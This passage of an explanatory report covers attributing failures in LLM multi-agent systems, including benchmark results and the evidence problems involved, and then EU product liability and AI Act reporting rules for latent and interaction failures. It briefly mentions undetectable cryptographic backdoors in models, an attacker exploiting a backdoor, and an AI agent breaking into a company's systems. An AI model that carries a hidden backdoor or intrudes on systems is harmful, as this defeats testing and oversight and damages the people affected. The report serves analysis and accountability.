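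Later methods have done considerably better. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how information passed between steps, picks up to four suspect steps, and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network on the internal activity of a language model as that model reads the log. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the 2025 results shown here and those of Liao and colleagues, the language model did not see the correct answer to the original task.

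| | Random guess | Best of the three 2025 methods | Liao and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One: agent | 12.0 | 53.4 | 74.1 | – |
| Magentic-One: step | 4.2 | 8.8 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
| Generated systems: agent | 29.1 | 51.1 | 66.7 | – |
| Generated systems: step | 19.1 | 16.6 | 50.0 | 45.4 |

The two newest methods each find the faulty step in about 19 of the 58 Magentic-One logs, so they still miss about two in three. A newer language model alone doesn't solve the problem either. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna read the logs step by step, and it found the faulty step in 19 per cent of the Magentic-One logs and 32 per cent of the others.

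Scores can be much higher on other benchmarks. Jin and colleagues' method found the right step in 91 per cent of cases on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. But that task was easier, because they had trained the method on other examples from the same collection and a random guess was right 26 per cent of the time. On TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the method scored 36 per cent on one group of logs and 27 per cent on another. A company whose product fails in a new way will have few similar failures to train on, so it is more likely to face the harder conditions.

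### Is there always one right answer?

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the Who&When logs, or almost half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers and settled these through discussion. The labels are their judgements about what would have happened if the mistake in each task had been corrected, and the experts did not rerun the tasks to check.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several answers can be valid and that benchmarks with a single label make language models look worse than they are. A model did well when researchers asked it the same question many times and compared its range of answers with those of several experts. The criticism is fair, but it probably doesn't explain most of the misses. The best methods miss two steps in three, whereas annotators in *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that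 operate a computer, independently chose the same step 85.8 per cent of the time.

Some disagreements about which part is faulty come from unclear boundaries between the parts' responsibilities. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes a log in which a language model repeatedly sent a badly formed request to a page-scrolling tool. The annotations attributed two of these errors to the tool and the next two to the model, although all four had the same cause. A clear specification would settle this, for example by making the model responsible for sending valid requests and the tool responsible for safely rejecting invalid ones.

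People may also disagree about which part is faulty because they are asking different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a task first went off course from the step whose correction would have saved it. An engineer may care about neither step if a simple check near the end would catch this failure and many others.

Interacting faults are especially hard to trace. *AgentEval* (2026) tested a method that gave the wrong cause in 28 per cent of cases. In 41 per cent of those errors, separate earlier failures had combined at one step, and in another 33 per cent the true cause was at least three steps earlier. Still, 72 per cent of the wrong answers were within one link of the right one, so an engineer could use them to decide where to start reading.

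Zhang and colleagues also found that their methods were more useful across many logs than for a single log. All three methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent was most often responsible. This would help a company that has hundreds of failures to study, but a rare interaction failure may leave only one log.

### Working out what happened first

All of these methods need a good record of events. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on multi-agent systems, calls the fidelity of the recorded data a critical prerequisite for finding the cause. Many devices record much less than the complete conversations in Who&When. They may log only errors, which helps little when the failure comes from an interaction. For example, the two hospital delivery robots that met in a corridor would have had no error to log.

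Limited storage also restricts how far back logs can go. A camera that produces two megabits of video a second fills about 22 gigabytes a day, so its maker may keep only the last few hours. A log that went back only 30 days would have missed the start of the 60-day failure that Wu documented. Makers can save space by keeping a small permanent record of software versions, settings and decisions, and saving the full inputs only around unusual events. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as unusual, and those rules can miss a silent failure because it looks normal.

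When two devices keep logs, their clocks may disagree. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds a month. Suppose one robot's log shows that it entered the corridor at 10:00:05 and the other's shows 10:00:07. If the clocks could differ by three seconds, either robot might have entered first.

Messages between devices can help, because a device must send a message before another can receive it, whatever their clocks show. An exchange of messages also allows an investigator to estimate the difference between two clocks. If device A sends a message at *t₁*, device B receives it at *t₂* and replies at *t₃*, and A receives the reply at *t₄*, then:

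*B's clock minus A's clock ≈ [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2*

Suppose A sends a message at 100.0 seconds and receives the reply at 100.3 by its own clock, while B receives the message at 103.1 and replies at 103.2 by its own. B's clock is ahead by (3.1 + 2.9) / 2, or 3 seconds. The messages spent a total of 0.2 seconds in transit, so this estimate can be wrong by at most 0.1 seconds. But the robots in the corridor may never have exchanged a message, in which case an investigator would need a third record that shows both, such as a security video.

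### Reproducing a failure after an update

A log records what happened, but an investigator usually has to run the system again to find out what would have happened under different conditions. By then, an automatic update may have replaced the failing version. Besides the version number, the investigator needs the old weights, the numerical code, the settings and, for an agent, the memory as it was before the failure. The maker can keep these fairly cheaply. A model with seven billion weights stored in 16 bits takes up 14 gigabytes, so 50 versions would fit on a one-terabyte disk. A customer whose device updates automatically may have no way to keep the old version.

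If a maker has kept every version, it can find the one that introduced a fault by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Six rounds are enough for 64 versions, as long as every later version also has the fault. An intermittent failure makes this much slower. If the faulty version fails in only 5 per cent of runs, the maker needs about 60 clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that a version is sound, so six rounds could take about 360 runs.

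Chance can also make a repair look successful. If an unchanged agent succeeds in three out of ten reruns of a failed task, one success after correcting a suspect step is only weak evidence that the correction worked. The investigator should run the task many times with and without the correction and compare the success rates. Differences between servers add more variation to the results.

Two products that both received updates shortly before a failure need four tests.

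| First product | Second product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Old version | Works |
| New version | Old version | Works |
| Old version | New version | Works |
| New version | New version | Fails |

With these results, the failure occurs only when both updates are installed, so each has a Shapley value of one half. If the third test had also failed, the second product's update would have been enough by itself to cause the failure. But the four tests are possible only if both makers have kept their old versions and somebody is allowed to run the two products together.

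### When another company holds half the evidence

Competing companies may be reluctant to share logs that contain trade secrets, customers' data or evidence against themselves. Each can examine its own device and truthfully report that it met its specification, as one would expect when the failure came from how the devices interacted. Outsiders may be unable to check a company's explanation. After the San Francisco stoppage, for example, it was unclear whether a failed mobile network had added to Waymo's queue of requests.

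Discovering that another company is involved can also take time. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a breach, and several days passed before OpenAI found that its agents were the likely source.

Sharing a recording of the other device's behaviour has limited value, because the recording shows only how that device responded to what actually happened. Suppose the first robot's maker changes its software so that the robot backs out of the corridor, then tests the change against a recording of the second robot. In the recording, the second robot stays still because the first one blocked its way. With the corridor clear, it might have moved forward or backed out too.

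The maker therefore needs the second robot or a working copy of its software. A competitor could supply a sealed copy that others can run but not inspect, or both companies could give their software to an independent laboratory. Either arrangement would be much easier to agree on before a failure, when neither company knows whether the evidence will count against it.

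## Who is responsible when the failure comes late or lies between products?

In the European Union, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without showing that anyone was careless. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is harder when the failure appears late or arises from an interaction between products. New EU rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 help claimants more, but they keep time limits that will expire before some latent faults appear.

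The rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. Each member state has to turn the new directive into national law. Its long preamble explains how lawmakers meant the articles to work.

### Why these failures are hard to prove

A claimant needs evidence about the product as it was when it failed. After several years, updates may have replaced the software and the maker may have deleted the logs. Victims of a silent failure may not even know that it harmed them. For example, if a hospital's model gives no warning about a patient who then dies, the family may never learn that the model should have given one. In an interaction failure, each maker can show that its product met its specification, and the but-for test may identify both products as causes or neither.

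Suppose a woman in Germany buys a new doorbell camera and a new front-door lock from different companies in January 2027. The lock is set to lock itself when the camera reports that nobody is near the door. The camera's neural network learned from very few pictures of snow, but the next three winters are mild, so the fault doesn't show. One evening in January 2030, she goes out in a white coat to clear snow from the path. The camera doesn't detect her, the lock shuts her out, and she has frostbite by the time a neighbour finds her. The camera is as accurate as its maker promised, and the lock worked as its manual describes.

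### Is either product defective?

The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the device or in the cloud, so it covers the camera's network. It leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for it.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect, so it can meet its specification and still be defective. Courts have to consider whether the product can keep learning after sale, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. The preamble gives a smart home as an example of such combined use. It also states that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

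The woman seems to have a stronger case against the lock's maker, which invited customers to connect cameras, could foresee that a camera would sometimes miss somebody, and could have added a keypad outside. The camera's maker can argue that a doorbell that occasionally misses a visitor is inconvenient but not unsafe. That argument would be much weaker if the company had advertised the camera as a way to control locks. Under the preamble, a warning in either manual cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

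If neither maker could have foreseen the combination, a court might find that neither product was defective. She would then get nothing under the directive, because it makes companies liable only for defective products.

### How she could get the evidence

Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the makers to disclose relevant evidence they hold. This might include both products' logs, the software versions installed that evening and the results of any tests in snow. The makers may have to compile documents for this purpose. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If a maker fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.

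A court order cannot recover a log that no longer exists. The court also presumes a defect if the law required a product to record how it operated and the product could not do so. The directive is less clear about a maker that routinely deleted its logs before anyone made a claim.

The evidence may also belong to a company that she isn't suing, such as the supplier of the camera's network. The directive leaves this problem to national law. Germany's new act lets courts order third parties to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Third parties can still refuse to reveal their own trade secrets. The act also lets a court appoint an expert to assess confidential material, which the other parties see only through their lawyers. This could help when two competing makers are in the same case and don't want to show each other their source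 code.

### When a court can presume the rest

A court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, as when a glass bottle explodes. Latent failures in neural networks will often not meet this test; for example, a lock that locks when it receives the expected message hasn't obviously malfunctioned.

A more useful presumption here applies when proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, despite any disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, along with cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant wouldn't have to give that explanation to show that proof would be too difficult.

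For example, an expert might test the same type of camera in snow and find that it misses a person in a white coat in 6 of 20 attempts. The test alone wouldn't prove what happened that evening, but if the lock's log also showed a message that nobody was at the door, a court could reasonably find it likely that the camera had missed her. The makers could rebut the presumption, for instance with a recording showing that the camera detected her.

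The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. That could matter a great deal for neural networks, since thousands of cameras may run identical weights. A later claimant would still need to show that her camera ran the same version and, if the failure involved an interaction, that the other product was similar.

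### Which maker has to pay?

The lock's maker is liable for a defective camera if it supplied the camera with the lock, agreed to the connection between them or presented the camera as part of its product. Making the connection technically possible or recommending a brand doesn't count as agreement. The table shows how other facts could change the result, assuming the claimant can prove a relevant defect.

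| What happened | Who may be liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| The lock's maker only recommended the camera. | Each maker, for defects in its own product. |
| The lock's maker presented the camera as part of the lock. | The lock's maker for both products, and the camera's maker for the camera. |
| The home internet connection failed and the lock became unsafe. | The lock's maker, but not the internet provider. |
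| An attacker used a security weakness in the camera. | The camera's maker, with no reduction because of the attacker. |
| The owner carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the injury. | The maker, but the court can reduce the compensation. |

The third row is also relevant to robotaxis. If the cars in Wuhan stopped in traffic because they lost their connection, a similar rule would focus on how the cars responded, regardless of who ran the network.

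If both the camera and the lock are defective, the woman can claim the full amount from either maker. Suppose she loses €60,000 and claims it all from the lock's maker. If a court later decides that the companies should share the cost equally, the lock's maker can recover €30,000 from the camera's maker. If the camera's maker has gone bankrupt, the lock's maker may bear the whole cost, but the woman still gets the full amount.

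The directive doesn't specify how makers should divide the compensation, so this depends on national law. A court could use a Shapley value, but it might also consider which maker could have prevented the injury more easily. A small software company may pay nothing, because a manufacturer that builds its software into a product can agree in advance not to recover the cost from the company. Such an agreement cannot reduce what the injured person is owed.

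### Updates and defects that arise after sale

Makers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. This wouldn't help the camera's maker, because its network had the weakness from the start. But suppose the camera had recognised people in snow until a 2029 update made it worse at this. The maker would still be liable, because the directive removes this defence for defects caused by software under the maker's control. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. According to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's reason for this approach is that such makers can still prevent defects after the product has left the factory.

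Drift is harder to fit into these rules. The camera's weights could stay the same while a new style of reflective coat becomes popular and makes people harder to detect. The maker might argue that the camera was as safe as anyone could expect in 2027. A claimant could reply that the maker could still have retrained the network and sent out an update. Under the articles, a maker cannot use the later-defect defence if the problem was a lack of updates needed for safety. But the preamble focuses on updates against cyberattacks, and states that the directive creates no duty to provide updates.

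The claimant seems to have the better argument while the maker is still updating the camera, because under the article on defects, whether a product is defective depends partly on when it leaves the maker's control. She would still have to persuade the court that an ageing network made the camera unsafe. A better product or update doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

### How long a claimant has

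She has three years to sue after she knows, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and which company can be liable. She knows about the frostbite at once. If she could not have discovered the camera's part in it until June 2031, she would have until June 2034 to sue its maker. Her time to sue the lock's maker might have started earlier.

Claims also have a limit of ten years from when the individual product went on the market, regardless of what the injured person knows. The limit rises to 25 years if the injury is slow to appear, but not if only the fault is slow to appear. Suppose a machine goes on the market in 2028 and soon gives a patient too much radiation, causing a cancer that appears in 2041. The patient could still have a claim. But if a camera goes on the market in January 2027 and works perfectly until it causes an injury in February 2038, a claim would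 be too late, even though the fault had been there all along.

A substantial modification restarts the ten years. Unless product-safety law has its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and changes or increases the danger. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can qualify, but routine updates don't. A small update in 2038 could therefore make the 2027 camera dangerous without giving anyone a new claim under the directive. An injured person might still have a claim under other national rules, such as negligence law.

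### Which countries have adopted the rules?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and at least four had done so by late November. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished by September, with drafts prepared in 12 other countries. Germany, one of the 12, published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, but Reed Smith is probably right, because it gives the date and number of Lithuania's act. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

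This matters to claimants because they generally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. National versions may also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect, and Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether this is allowed.

The old directive still applies to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. The new one originally covered only products placed on the market after that date, which left out those from the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed that gap. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the old and new rules are likely to run side by side for about ten years. If the woman had bought a camera already on the market in 2025, she would have had to rely on the old rules.

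### What if nobody could have found the defect?

A maker can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. It depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the company itself knew.

Supporters of the rule can argue that no precaution would have prevented the injury, and that a company cannot insure sensibly against a danger nobody can describe. The preamble defends the rule as a fair way to share risk. Opponents can reply that the injured person was even less able to discover the defect, while the company earned money from the product and can spread the cost. If an undiscoverable fault in 100,000 cameras injures two people who each lose €50,000, adding €1 to the price of each camera would cover both losses. However, a company that doesn't know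 about the fault cannot tell whether to add €1 or €100.

Because countries disagree, the directive lets them limit or exclude the defence under certain conditions. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it and Hungary restricts it for medicines, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

The defence may protect makers of neural networks less than they hope, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, regardless of the expense. A developer who took enough pictures in snow would have found the camera's weakness. Several million tests can reveal even a fault that occurs once in a million uses. A maker would have a better argument if it had unknowingly bought a model with a cryptographic backdoor that no feasible test could detect.

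Makers can point out, as Eversheds Sutherland notes, that the test concerns the particular defect. Knowing that every network makes some mistakes doesn't mean a maker could have found this one. But knowledge also advances while a product is in use. The article refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" during the time the maker controlled it, and a maker might claim the right to choose the earlier date. The preamble doesn't settle this, because one passage mentions only the period of control and another repeats both times. If the whole period of control counts, a maker that can still update its cameras in 2029 cannot rely on the defect having been undiscoverable in 2027.

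### What the withdrawn AI directive left open

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, including claims against organisations that use AI. Such claims still depend on national law.

Under the new product liability rules, people can claim compensation for injury, property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. The rules don't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so a driver who overpays for petrol because two pricing programs have adapted to each other can't claim. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company can't claim either, because only natural persons can.

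In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether to revive the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. That answer is incomplete, because the Act mainly regulates companies and doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, but this also misses the main gap, because the new product liability rules already apply when a defective AI product injures somebody.

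### How the United States differs

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. American courts commonly distinguish a manufacturing defect, which makes one unit differ from its design, from a design defect, which every unit shares. A weakness in a network's weights looks more like a design defect. In design defect cases, courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so a claimant may need an expert to describe a better network. The EU directive does not require claimants to show a safer alternative design.

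Regulators can also act before anybody wins compensation. NHTSA can order a recall of vehicles with a safety defect, although manufacturers usually start one themselves. A recall can protect future passengers, but it doesn't compensate people already harmed, and Waymo's school-bus recall shows that the faulty behaviour may continue afterwards. In the EU, a court considers a recall when it decides whether a product was defective, but the recall alone doesn't create a presumption that it was.

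### Duties to monitor and report

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to monitor its performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains.

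AI CERTs, a training company, lists reporting deadlines of ten days after a death and two days after a widespread infringement or an incident involving critical infrastructure. The deadline for other serious incidents is fifteen days. If an organisation using the system cannot reach the provider, it must report the incident itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. Authorities then have seven days to act. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gives early detection of risks as one aim of these duties. But the deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so reporting does little about silent failures unless monitoring detects them.

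The EU has postponed the main high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force from 27 July 2026 according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for systems the Act lists by use, such as those that screen job applicants. Systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The duties to monitor and report are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The duties will therefore probably have little effect before the new dates.

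Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely for convenience or automation. The maker of a camera that greets visitors could therefore fall outside the duties even if somebody else's lock relies on it. Product liability law is stricter here because foreseeable use with other products counts as well as the maker's intentions.

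Cars are largely outside these duties too. Only a few articles of the Act apply to their product group, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, and separate vehicle rules govern cars instead.

One reporting duty already covers connected products much more broadly. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product or that a severe security incident has occurred. Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026) says a full notification must follow within 72 hours. The camera's maker would probably have to report an attacker who used a backdoor to hide from the camera, but not the camera's failure to detect its owner in snow.
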